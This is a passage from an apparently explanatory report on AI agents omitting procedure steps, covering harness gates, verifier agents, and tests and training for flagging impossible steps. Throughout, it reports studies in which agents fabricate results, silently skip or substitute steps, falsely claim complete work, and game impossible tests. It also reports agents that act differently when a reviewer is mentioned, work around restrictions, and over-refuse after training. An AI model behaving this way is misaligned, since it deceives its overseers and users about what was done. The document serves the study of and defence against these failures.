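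These figures are weaker evidence about omissions than they appear, because the most common failure without a gate was repeating a finished step, which is an error of commission. In one run, the agent noted that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then repeated it. Most of the rise from 0.38 to 0.98 probably comes from preventing repeated or cancelled steps, not from recovering missing ones.

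A better brief may be enough for a strong model. Working from the conversation alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes when the brief didn't say that each step should happen only once. When a sentence saying so was added, it succeeded in all 32.

### Where to keep the record of progress

The harness of a long-running agent has to record what has been done and what remains. Agent frameworks mostly keep this record as text, such as the prose task ledger in Magentic-One. Workflow engines such as Temporal and Airflow enforce the order of steps, but developers have to write the workflow in advance.

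In Zhang and colleagues' tests, replacing the conversation with a memory system hurt performance the most. The agent then saw only the plan, the last two exchanges and any earlier messages or notes the system retrieved. It succeeded in at most 2% of episodes, and most of the failures were omissions. A search can find what someone said earlier, but the next request may contain nothing to show that another step is still due. When the agent kept the full conversation and also received the retrieved messages, success on ten-step plans rose to 0.67, compared with 0.38 for the conversation alone.

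Agents also did better with a record they wrote themselves. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70% of the ten-step episodes when it kept its own ledger and 55% when it read an accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state influences an agent more than reading it does. But nothing verified the ledger, and the agent still repeated finished steps 21 to 27 times per 128 episodes.

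An unverified record is riskier when a gate acts on it. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the gate's record, an average of about 0.8 errors per episode lowered success from 0.98 to 0.72, and 1.9 errors lowered it to 0.41. A reasonable design for a long task therefore lets the agent keep notes for its own use, while the harness maintains a separate record that changes only when a receipt arrives.

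### Deliver one step at a time

The harness can reveal only the current step instead of giving the agent the whole procedure and tracking its progress. Schabert and Peters compared the two approaches in 15,475 trials across 13 types of procedure. The model either had the whole rewritten procedure in its prompt or received one step at a time from a server, which released the next step after the model reported on the current one.

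Their measure of adherence is the share of runs in which the model called at least half of the expected tools.

| Model | Adherence with the whole procedure | Adherence with one step at a time | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 points (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 points |

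Correct answers from runs below this threshold fell from 2.1–4.5% of trials to 0.2–0.3%. The change was clearest in a procedure for checking the identity of business customers. When models received the whole procedure at once, 31–49% of each model's correct answers bypassed the prescribed checks, compared with 0–8% when they received one step at a time.

Calling half the tools is a low standard, since a run can omit several steps and still pass. When every expected tool was required, GLM 5 fell from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. This reversal is hard to interpret because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task requires. Schabert and Peters found that a list based on correct runs of one method, whether whole-procedure or step-by-step delivery, made the other method look worse by a similar margin. Determining whether these two models omitted more would require an independent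 step table.

The server may allow omissions because it releases the next step when the model reports a result, relying on the agent's own account. Requiring a receipt before each new step would be stricter.

The lower accuracy of the three larger models has two likely causes. Step delivery removed shortcuts that had produced some of their correct answers, and it kept the models from looking ahead, which hurt in procedures with many branches. Averaged over the four models, the share of correct answers backed by adequate tool use fell by 21.6 percentage points in a video-classification procedure. That share rose by 39.8 points in a procedure for detecting false traffic data, which models had often failed to follow when given all of it at once.

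An agent that sees one step at a time is also less able to work around a badly written procedure. In a pilot, a customer-service procedure led models to escalate cases before checking whether they were already resolved. Step delivery lowered accuracy by 14 points, and reordering the decision reduced the loss to 4 points. Schabert and Peters found and corrected such faults using records from step delivery. Those records came from the same tasks they later used for evaluation, which may have favoured step delivery. The method also cost roughly two to three times as much to run.

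### What a gate can and cannot do

A gate checks only the actions an agent attempts, so it can block a wrong action but can't make the agent take a step it has skipped.

Zhang and colleagues counted 68 omissions that remained with the gate in place across ten configurations of Qwen3-235B. The gate caused 35 of them by wrongly recording the step as blocked. In another 17, the agent declined to act despite a directive to proceed, and in the other 16 it used the wrong code or work-order number.

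A gate can still reduce omissions when a later action depends on the missing step. In the software release, the harness can block the database update until the backup service has returned a backup number. The agent may fail to create a backup, but it then can't complete the release. No later step depends on the final message to the support team, so the harness can treat the end of the run as an action and keep the release open until the chat system has a record of the message.

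Some steps don't need the agent. If the backup always uses the same command, the harness can run it before every database update, so the agent can't omit it.

Which actions a safeguard checks matters as much as how accurately it checks them. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, point out that many customer-service safeguards check only actions that change an account. A telecoms agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer how to fix it and verify the repair, all without changing the account. Such a safeguard would never run, so it couldn't detect a missing diagnosis. They prove that even a perfect checker can guarantee a valid procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first to violate that procedure.

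Gates also fail when the software misidentifies which step is due. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the user's requests, the software still identified the right step about 97.6% of the time, or about one error per 44-turn episode. Success fell from 1.00 to 0.78 with the gate and from 0.92 to 0.58 with directives alone. If the software wrongly told the agent that a step was already done, an agent that followed the software's directions skipped it. Success did not fall significantly with the conversation alone or with the checklist.

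A gate works less well on PM-Bench, a test in which the agent must recognise from free text that a deferred task has come due. Qwen3-235B scored 0.77 when it could see the record and 0.70–0.72 with directives or a gate. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 from the conversation alone and 0.55 with a gate that enforced the software's judgement. That gate blocked about 22 of the agent's choices per run, and it turned 17 of them from correct actions into omissions because the tasks were due.

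Even where a gate helps, displaying the same information may help nearly as much. On the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 0.39 to 0.54, while displaying the same information instead raised it to 0.52. The gate made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted the changes that the gate would have blocked.

The gate also has to report each refusal to the agent immediately. With Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused entries appeared in replies that read as if the work was complete. When the gate reported each refusal in the same turn, none of 89 refused entries did.

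### Review by a second agent

Kang and colleagues built PolicyGuide, which uses a second agent, the verifier, to review work in progress. Before the first agent replies to a customer, the verifier reads the conversation and locates it in a graph of the company's procedure. It then tells the agent which requirement to meet next. In each turn, the harness also stops the agent's first premature attempt to change an account and runs the verifier again.

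In the main test, GPT-5.4 played both roles. With PolicyGuide, 56.2% of 160 runs on τ²-bench's telecoms tasks achieved the right outcome and passed every check of the procedure, compared with 17.5% for the agent alone and 13.1% for PolicyGuard, an earlier system that checks only account changes. The checks covered identification, diagnosis, consent, the order of repairs and final verification, so failures include steps in the wrong order as well as omissions. Among PolicyGuide's runs with the right outcome, 36.6% still failed at least one check.

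Kang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows the share of 40 telecoms tasks in which all four runs reached the right outcome.

| Version | All four runs succeeded |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 25.0% |
| Agent with the procedure graph in its own prompt | 32.5% |
| Agent and verifier, with the policy as ordinary text | 35.0% |
| Agent and verifier, with the graph and a saved position in it | 67.5% |

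A second copy of the model, acting as a verifier with the policy text, helped in only about four more tasks. The gain was large when the verifier also had an explicit procedure and a record of the agent's progress. Giving the agent the graph without a verifier did not produce the same gain, and on retail tasks it lowered the result from 57.5% to 35.0%.

These results fit the detection studies, in which model judges found more omissions when they worked from a list, so the second agent should have the step table when it reviews the work. A program should check any receipts it can read, so that the second agent can concentrate on steps that need judgement, such as checking whether the tests covered the new feature.

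Whether a copy of the same model can catch an omission depends on the cause. If the agent does a step in most runs but happened to leave it out of this one, a copy may well notice. A copy is less likely to catch an omission caused by a shared misconception, because its errors and the agent's are then highly dependent, in THERP's terms. For example, if the agent skips a backup on the mistaken grounds that adding a column can't cause data loss, its copy will probably accept the reason.

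Using a different model as the reviewer reduces this problem only if the two models have different misconceptions, but in the cockpit tests, four models often gave the same wrong reason for omitting a step. The reviewer should at least look at the receipts before it sees the worker's reasoning, so that a persuasive excuse can't bias that check. A person who knows the procedure is a better reviewer for omissions that several models share.

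A reviewer can introduce errors too. In an audit, Kang and colleagues attributed 10 of 18 failures to the verifier, which had told the agent to transfer a customer to a human too soon. In the reactor study, the team of agents also made some kinds of error that the single agent never made. PolicyGuide's verifier costs about $0.40 per conversation, so an organisation may want to reserve it for procedures where omissions have serious consequences.

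People can also omit the review itself. Love and colleagues interviewed 59 people in construction, mining, and oil and gas, and collected 85 cases of omission. They classed 51 (60%) as deliberate departures from procedure, including skipped design reviews. One interviewee described skipping reviews when the schedule became critical, and people often assumed that someone would catch omissions later. An agent might also skip a review or leave checks to the reviewer. The harness should therefore start the review automatically, and the worker's checklist should still include its own checks.

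### Match the measure to the cause

The table applies these measures to the software release, using the causes of omission identified from traces and repeated runs.

| Cause of omission | Measure | In the software release |
|---|---|---|
| Never known | Add the step to the procedure, with its trigger and exact tool | State that every database update needs a backup and name the command |
| Done in some runs but not others | Deliver one step at a time and require a receipt before the next | Show step 10 only after the backup service returns a number |
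| Planned and then dropped | Give a reminder when the step is due | Mention the support team as soon as the live check passes |
| Rejected for a stated reason | Answer the objection in the procedure and guard the next action | Explain how a new column can cause data loss, and refuse an update without a backup |
| Cut off by early stopping | Check the receipts when the agent tries to finish | Refuse to close the release and return the list of missing steps |
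| Impossible | Restore access or give the step to a person | Replace the password that the monitoring service rejected |

A gate at the end of the run needs an exception for impossible steps. Without one, an agent that can't reach the monitoring service will keep trying until its budget runs out, or look for a way to produce a receipt without doing the check.

The first thing to fix in this example is a missed trigger. In five releases, the agent failed to notice that the database had changed, which led to 20 of its 36 omissions. At the start of each release, the harness can run the script that compares the old and new code, then add the four database steps to the agent's list if the database has changed. If the agent then does all four, 16 omissions remain in 1,800 opportunities, so the omission rate falls from 2.0% to 0.9%. The share of releases with an omission falls by a smaller proportion,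 from 19% to 14%, because the other omissions are spread over 14 releases.

The script may miss some changes, such as those an engineer makes directly in the database. An agent that relies on the script might then do worse than it would have without it, as the prescribers did when their alerts failed. The team should include releases in which the script misses a change and test whether the agent still notices it.

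## Test whether the agent reports what it could not do

No checklist or gate can make an agent do a step that is impossible. If the monitoring service rejects the agent's password, for example, the agent can't check the live service. It can still flag the problem, which means stating explicitly that it cannot do, or has not done, a required step. Someone can then replace the password or do the check. Without a flag, anyone who relies on the agent's report may assume that the check took place.

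### Three chances to flag

An agent can report that it can't do a step before starting the task, when it meets the obstacle, or in its final report. Before a software release, it can compare the procedure with its tools and notice that it has no way to back up the database. It can't foresee a rejected password this way, so the earliest it can realistically report that problem is step 17, when the login fails. Reporting a missing check in the final report is still useful, but reporting a missing backup there may be too late, because the agent may already have updated the database.

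To test flagging, the analyst needs runs with a step they know is impossible. They take a release that the agent can complete and remove a tool, permission or input that one step needs. They also keep the original release in the test as a matched version, because otherwise an agent that flags everything would get a perfect score.

The analyst then puts each impossible step into one of four groups:

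- **Flag.** The agent discloses the problem, even if it also tries something else.
- **Silent skip.** The agent leaves the step out and doesn't disclose it.
- **Substitute action.** The agent does something else in place of the step, such as backing up the test database, and doesn't disclose the change.
- **Fabrication.** The agent invents a result or a receipt, such as a backup number.

The table shows invented counts for 120 releases with a database change, each with one impossible step.

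| What the analyst removes | Flag | Silent skip | Substitute action | Fabrication | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup tool (step 9) | 30 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 40 |
| Permission to read the monitoring data (step 17) | 24 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 40 |
| The support team's address (step 20) | 18 | 17 | 4 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 15 | 5 | 120 |

Suppose the agent also wrongly flags the same steps in 8 of 120 matched releases where they are possible. Of its 72 correct flags, 52 come before it takes any further step and 20 only in the final report. In 36 of the 48 runs without a flag, the final report describes the impossible step as done. These invented counts give four measures:

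| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible steps flagged | 72 / 120 | 60% |
| Flags that were warranted | 72 / (72 + 8) | 90% |
| Impossible steps flagged without delay | 52 / 120 | 43% |
| False claims of completion | 36 / 120 | 30% |

Delay is the number of steps the agent takes after the first evidence that a step is impossible and before it flags the problem. If the backup fails at step 9 and the agent completes steps 10 to 20 before mentioning it, the delay is 11 steps. An average delay would leave out the 48 runs with no flag, so an agent could improve its average by never flagging the hard cases. The share of runs flagged without delay avoids this problem.

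The 90% figure depends on half the releases having an impossible step. As with detectors of dropped steps, false alarms would outnumber correct flags if impossible steps were rare. If 20 in 1,000 releases had one, only 16% of the flags would be correct. The analyst should therefore also report the false-alarm rate, which is 8 / 120, or 6.7%.

The analyst also has to confirm that the step is impossible. An agent with access to a command line might make a valid backup without the backup tool and would then have nothing to report.

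### Flags before starting

Early tests of whether models report what they cannot do used questions rather than tasks. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including ones with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer. An agent that carries on despite such problems may change a database as well as give a wrong answer.

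In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested agents by removing tools. They collected successful runs by three models on tasks from four benchmarks, then removed the tools that all three had used. This produced 1,036 tasks. Annotators checked 283 of them and agreed that 94.7% were impossible.

Before starting each task, the agents had to judge whether it was possible and reply with a stop signal if it was not. GPT-5.5 carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, with 73.9%. Agents that carried on used two to five times as many tokens as those that stopped. The instructions asked for this judgement, so the agents probably flagged tasks as impossible more often than they would have unprompted.

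Reasoning reduced wrong continuations by 14.6 percentage points for two medium-sized Qwen models but increased them from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest. Separating planning from execution had a larger effect. Qwen3.5-122B continued in 57.8% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but in no more than 4.1% when it wrote the plan and another model carried it out. A planner that rejected every task would score 0%, so the evaluation should also measure how often the planner rejects possible tasks.

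Cheng and colleagues checked 100 of the runs in which the agent carried on and found that in 91 of them it gave a final answer without calling any required tool. They count these answers as correct and suggest that the models had memorised them from public benchmarks. However, their count of "correct" answers for each model equals the number of runs in which that model carried on, so some of the answers may have been fabricated rather than remembered.

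### Flags on meeting the obstacle

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both early and later flags with 263 matched pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing tool or a conflicting record, that makes it wrong to proceed in one of them. An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the other task and explicitly declines or asks for clarification in that one. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p passes p(1 − p) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

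Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of the pairs. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should not. How well a model did the tasks did not predict how well it declined them.

Models passed an average of 67% of the pairs in which a tool was missing from the start and about 56% of those in which a tool failed during the run. The gap was large for Gemini 3.1 Pro (96.7% against 49.2%), but GPT-5.5 did about equally well on both. An analyst therefore can't assume an agent that notices a missing tool will also report a broken one.

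Liu and colleagues checked both what the agent did and what it told the user. In the tasks where agents should not have acted, they found four outcomes:

| Did the agent take the wrong action? | Did it decline or ask? | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 59.9% |
| No | No | 17.8% |
| Yes | No | 19.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.6% |

The second row is close to a silent skip, because the agent stopped without telling the user why. The last row includes runs where the agent cancelled a flight, found that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and only then declined. A test that checked only the agent's messages would count most of these late refusals as successes.

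Some obstacles appear only when the agent interprets a result. In DMAIC-Bench, agents analyse data from industrial quality projects, where a failed check can rule out the next analysis. For example, the agent must first check the gauge used to measure the parts. If the gauge causes more than 30% of the measured variation, comparisons based on its readings aren't valid. In the matched version, the agent reaches the same point, but the data pass the check.

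In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that 13 models chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. Miscalculation explains only part of the gap. In 272 of the latter decisions, the agent had reported the correct result of the check, but it still took the wrong route in 201 of them (74%). In 174 of those 201, the failed check appeared in the trace before the analysis it ruled out.

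Running an invalid analysis is an error of commission, but it doesn't always mislead the reader, because the agent can leave the result out of its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where they should have stopped or changed course (95% interval 31% to 61%). This rate is lower than the one measured from the traces, but still serious.

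Instructions had a large effect on some models. When Peng and colleagues told agents that a justified stop would count as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on decisions to stop or change course. Measurements of how often an agent reports what it could not do are hard to interpret unless the researchers also report whether the prompt gave the agent permission to stop.

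### False claims in the final report

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) tested 11 older models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. When the file-reading tool was broken, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of runs and Kimi K2 in 97.5%. In another test, the agent couldn't read the requested file but could read one with a similar name. GLM-4.5 used the similarly named file without saying so in 90% of runs. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote a fake one and saved it under the requested name.

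Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if it disclosed a substitution or simulation in any way, so these figures don't count openly improvised answers as dishonest. Agents concealed failures more often when the user required a strict output format, such as a multiple-choice answer. A report form for a software release should therefore include "not done" as an option for every step.

Agents also substitute other actions when a restriction blocks them. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

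Agents make false claims even when nothing prevents them from doing the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files that fit in their context. One of the five tasks was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The prompt asked agents to describe how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had received even one line unique to that file.

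In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file completely unread. The table shows how agents described these incomplete reviews. Each named model had 100 runs.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Gap disclosed | Gap not mentioned | Falsely claimed to be complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
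| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All 12 models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

In 80.4% of incomplete reviews, agents either made a false claim or did not mention the gap. Counting only false claims would make Grok 4.6 look much more honest than the others, even though it did not mention the gap in 54 runs.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that left files unread but claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. These rates may not apply to ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks to make thorough review demanding and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus.

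False claims are also common in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the record of each session and found a false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). That figure includes wrong technical explanations and misread results, so it is not a rate of silent skips. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated the task's success.

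False claims of success can also be measured as a share of failures. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents designed to give an explicit completion signal claimed success in 75.8% of their failed runs. This share can rise as an agent improves. If an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks and falsely claims success in 20, the share is 50%. If it later fails only 10 and falsely claims success in 8, the share is 80%, even though it makes fewer than half as many false claims.

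Yang and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that checks a report's claims against the trace. It scored 93% on macro-F1, an average of its accuracy scores for faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model with a one-line request scored about 13 points lower. But a detector of false claims can't find steps that are missing from the report, so the analyst still needs the step table to find them.

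### What the developers publish

Anthropic's system cards describe the tests it runs on new models, and several of these tests involve impossible tasks. The Claude 4 card (Anthropic, 2025) included one as early as May 2025, called "Claude Code Impossible Tasks". Anthropic later corrected the figures it published for this test.

*Section 4a*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives newer figures for impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview gamed the task in 37.5% of cases, and in 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. The instruction reduced gaming much more in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, but didn't eliminate it.

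According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the same card describes a test of missing tools and inputs. In 500 prompts, the user requests work that needs a tool the model doesn't have, such as one for reading files or running code. Another 500 prompts refer to a missing attachment. The test measures whether the model pretends to have what is missing, a situation similar to the first moment for flagging.

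Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of a later card, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Smyth and colleagues, however, found that Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of 100 runs. The two results could both be right, since the tests use different tasks and definitions of dishonesty, but the improvement on Anthropic's test may not extend to long reviews.

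Other developers' results are harder to compare. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro described tests without giving many of the results.

### When an agent recognises the test

An agent may behave better if it suspects a test, and a tool that disappears could make it suspicious. Smyth and colleagues tried to avoid this by using ordinary prompts and leaving every tool working. They note that if models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the true rates of overclaiming are higher than the measured rates.

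An organisation can check whether the agent recognises planted obstacles as a test by comparing them with obstacles that arise in normal use, such as expired passwords and service outages, which the harness records. If the release agent flags 60% of planted obstacles but only 30% of natural ones, it may have recognised the test. The gap could also arise because the natural obstacles are harder to notice, so the analyst should compare similar ones, such as a planted and a genuine password failure that return the same error message.

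### Unnoticed or concealed

An agent can't flag an omission it hasn't noticed. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user reported that some database tables were missing, and the agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist. The code silently discarded every command because each one began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user restarted the server, saw the same errors and complained. It should have tested its fix before claiming success, but nothing in this account suggests it knew the fix had failed.

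An omission is concealed if the agent knew about it and still left it out of the report or described the step as done. The trace can help to distinguish this from an unnoticed omission:

| What the trace shows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No sign of the failure ever reached the agent | Unnoticed |
| A tool result showed the failure, but the agent never mentioned it | Could be either |
| The agent wrote that the step had failed, then reported it as done | Concealed, if that note was still in its context |

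Many cases fall in the middle row. In the *AgentAbstain* tasks where the problem appeared during the run, 74% of the failures to decline came after a tool result had revealed it. The information was in the agent's context, but the agent may not have recognised its importance. AeroCopilotBench has a label for steps that an agent lists and then omits, or falsely claims to have done, but this label doesn't show whether the agent recognised the omission either.

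The last row gives the strongest evidence. *DecepEval* (2026) describes runs in which agents correctly identified a failure or defect while working and then overstated what they had completed. In all three types of task, deception was more common when the prompt gave the agent a reason to mislead than when it was neutral. If an incentive changes the report but not the agent's understanding of the problem, failure to notice the problem is a poor explanation for the misleading report.

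The analyst should check what the agent could still see when it wrote the report. The harness may have removed the early part of a long run from its context. If another agent did the work, the agent that wrote the report may never have seen the evidence of failure. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

The analyst can also question a copy of the agent. In the software release, the harness saves the run just before the final report and prompts the copy to list the required steps that have no receipt. If the copy names the live check but the original reports it as done, the agent had the information it needed to report the check correctly. This doesn't prove concealment, because the question may have led the copy to look for a gap that the original had overlooked. The retractions that Yang and colleagues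 collected have the same weakness. Agents made them after being challenged, so they don't show what the agents knew when they wrote their reports.

For now, an analyst can often establish that a report contradicts what the agent wrote earlier, but not that the agent meant to deceive anyone. Evidence from inside the model might eventually help show intent. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, even when they don't decline to answer. But that study used questions rather than long tasks with tools.

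## Train the agent to flag inability early

Ordinary training may teach agents not to report steps they can't do. Developers train most agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores the agent's attempts at many tasks, and behaviour that scores well becomes more common. Smyth and colleagues suggest that an agent may score higher by claiming its work is complete than by admitting a gap. They also point out that if the training tasks take little effort, the agent always does the work it reports. Training then never favours doing the work over claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only in real use, when finishing a task takes more effort.

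### How much a flag has to earn

Suppose an agent meets an impossible step during training. If it skips the step silently and the grader doesn't notice, it earns 1, as if it had done the step. If the grader catches the skip, which happens with probability d, the agent loses c. If it flags the step, it earns r. A silent skip is worth (1 − d) × 1 − d × c on average, so flagging pays when:

r > (1 − d) − dc

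If c = 0.5 and the grader catches 20% of skips, a silent skip has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the reward for flagging must be more than 0.7. If the grader catches 60%, the skip's expected reward falls to 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the reward for flagging only has to exceed 0.1. If it catches more than about 67%, the skip's expected reward is negative, so flagging is better even with no reward.

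A large reward for flagging can also lead the agent to flag steps it could have done. If a success earns 1, a failed honest attempt earns 0, and a flag earns r, the agent does better by flagging whenever its probability of success is below r. With r just above 0.7, it flags steps that it would complete two times out of three, while with r just above 0.1, it flags only steps that it would fail at least about nine times out of ten. Better detection allows a smaller reward, which reduces needless flagging.

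A heavier penalty can partly replace better detection. At d = 0.2, raising c from 0.5 to 3.5 also lowers the threshold to 0.1. But if the detector mistakes a completed step for a skipped one, the agent loses 4.5 points instead of 1.5.

A developer who made the step impossible can give a reward r only for warranted flags, so the agent gets no reward for giving up on feasible steps. But an agent that thinks the step has a 50% chance of being impossible then expects a reward of only r/2 for flagging it. For flagging to have a higher expected reward than silently skipping the step, r must exceed 1.4 when d = 0.2, but only 0.2 when d = 0.6.

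The chance of being caught does seem to affect real models, though they don't calculate like this. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 sixty coding tasks with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The model added a special case to pass the test in 22 of them. When the prompt included a notice that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, this fell to 8, with no drop in success on normal versions of the tasks. A sentence telling the model not to special-case tests reduced it to 1, even though it didn't mention detection. A clear instruction takes almost no effort to add, so developers should try one before training.

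### Supervised examples of good flags

The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. For the software release, a developer could take runs in which the monitoring service rejected the password, cut each one off just after the rejection, and add the message the agent should have sent. That message would include the blocked step, the error and what a person needs to do. The training set also needs runs in which the login works and the agent carries on, or the agent may learn to flag every login.

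*Spilling the Beans* (2025) builds 770 examples in matched pairs from 385 school-level questions, with a correct answer in one example of each pair and a wrong answer in the other. In both, the user asks whether the answer was true and the model replies honestly. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to report their own covert misbehaviour with a tool call as they worked, and the agents still reported it in test runs about twice as long as the training runs.

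Supervised examples can produce large gains on a narrow task. *BAGEN* (2026) asks agents partway through a task whether they can still finish within their budget. On a box-pushing puzzle, supervised training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model either called every task impossible or exploited the reward with badly formatted answers. Models trained with both methods kept only 17–36% of their reward on a different kind of task.

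Imitation can also teach a model to give up on unfamiliar tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen3 models supervised training on correct solutions and valid refusals for puzzles that involve combining numbers to reach a target. This worked well on those puzzles. On Sudoku, which the training did not include, both models refused at least 90% of the puzzles and solved none, although they had solved about half before the training.

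### Credit for warranted flags

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives one score for a correct answer and a lower score for everything else. A refusal then scores no higher than a wrong answer, which encourages the model to guess. In *TruthRL* (2025), this kind of reward quickly reduced abstention to almost zero. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on answers a program can check weakened abstention in the Tülu models. When Guan and colleagues trained their 8B model this way, the share of puzzles it answered wrongly instead of refusing, among the number puzzles it failed to solve, rose from 65.5% to 99%.

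Reasoning itself is probably not the main cause, because reasoning models can learn to abstain under a different reward. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* also describes an intervention that makes reasoning models abstain more often on unanswerable questions. In most settings, their accuracy on answerable questions changes little.

The usual correction is a reward with three levels, such as 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability p of success has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so abstaining is better when p is below 50%. If the reward for abstaining is r, the threshold is (1 + r)/2.

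Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested four values of r on about 100 medical exam questions:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Abstaining pays when the chance of success is below | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite answered about 45% of the questions correctly before training. If its confidence barely differed between questions it could and couldn't answer, its estimated chance of success would be roughly 45% on all of them, and it would start abstaining from nearly everything once the threshold passed that level. This would explain the sudden jump. A reward that suits one model can therefore make another abstain from almost every question.

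The training algorithm can make the jump worse. A common method compares several answers to the same question and rescales their scores within the group. *KARL* (2026) points out that when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining always scores above average. If the group is split evenly between the two, the rescaled score for abstaining is the same whether the original score was −0.9 or 0.3. Lowering the reward for abstaining therefore doesn't stop training from favoring it on questions that the model currently gets wrong but could learn to answer.

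If a model never refuses, training has no refusals to reward. Guan and colleagues create them by rewriting the model's failed attempts. They keep the reasoning up to the wrong answer, replace the answer with a refusal and a summary of what the model tried, and score the new version 0 alongside the original's −1. With the three-level reward alone, their 8B model still gave a wrong answer instead of refusing on about 99% of the puzzles it failed to solve. Adding the rewritten attempts reduced this to 7%. A developer could do the same for runs in which an agent silently skips part of a task, rewriting them from the point where the obstacle first appeared.

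The gains have to be weighed against the correct answers a model no longer gives. The table also includes *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tested models fine-tuned to abstain when their sources don't support an answer, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which tested a reward that checks answers against retrieved documents.

| Test | Gain | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, 8B, number puzzles | Wrong answers as a share of unsolved puzzles fell from 65.5% to 7.0% | 59.7% to 61.0% |
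| The same model, Sudoku | Fell from 89.4% to 43.0% | 46.9% to 46.3% |
| Their 14B model, Sudoku | Fell from 80.5% to 36.0% | 50.8% to 44.9% |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen 4B, r = 0.3 | Wrong answers fell from 27.3% to 10.3% of all questions | 65.4% to 48.0% |
| *DeclineCraft*, 7B | Correct abstentions rose from 57.0% to 89.7% | 57.9% to 24.5% |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, 8B, science questions | Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 49.4% to 60.9% | Fell by less than 15% of the original figure |

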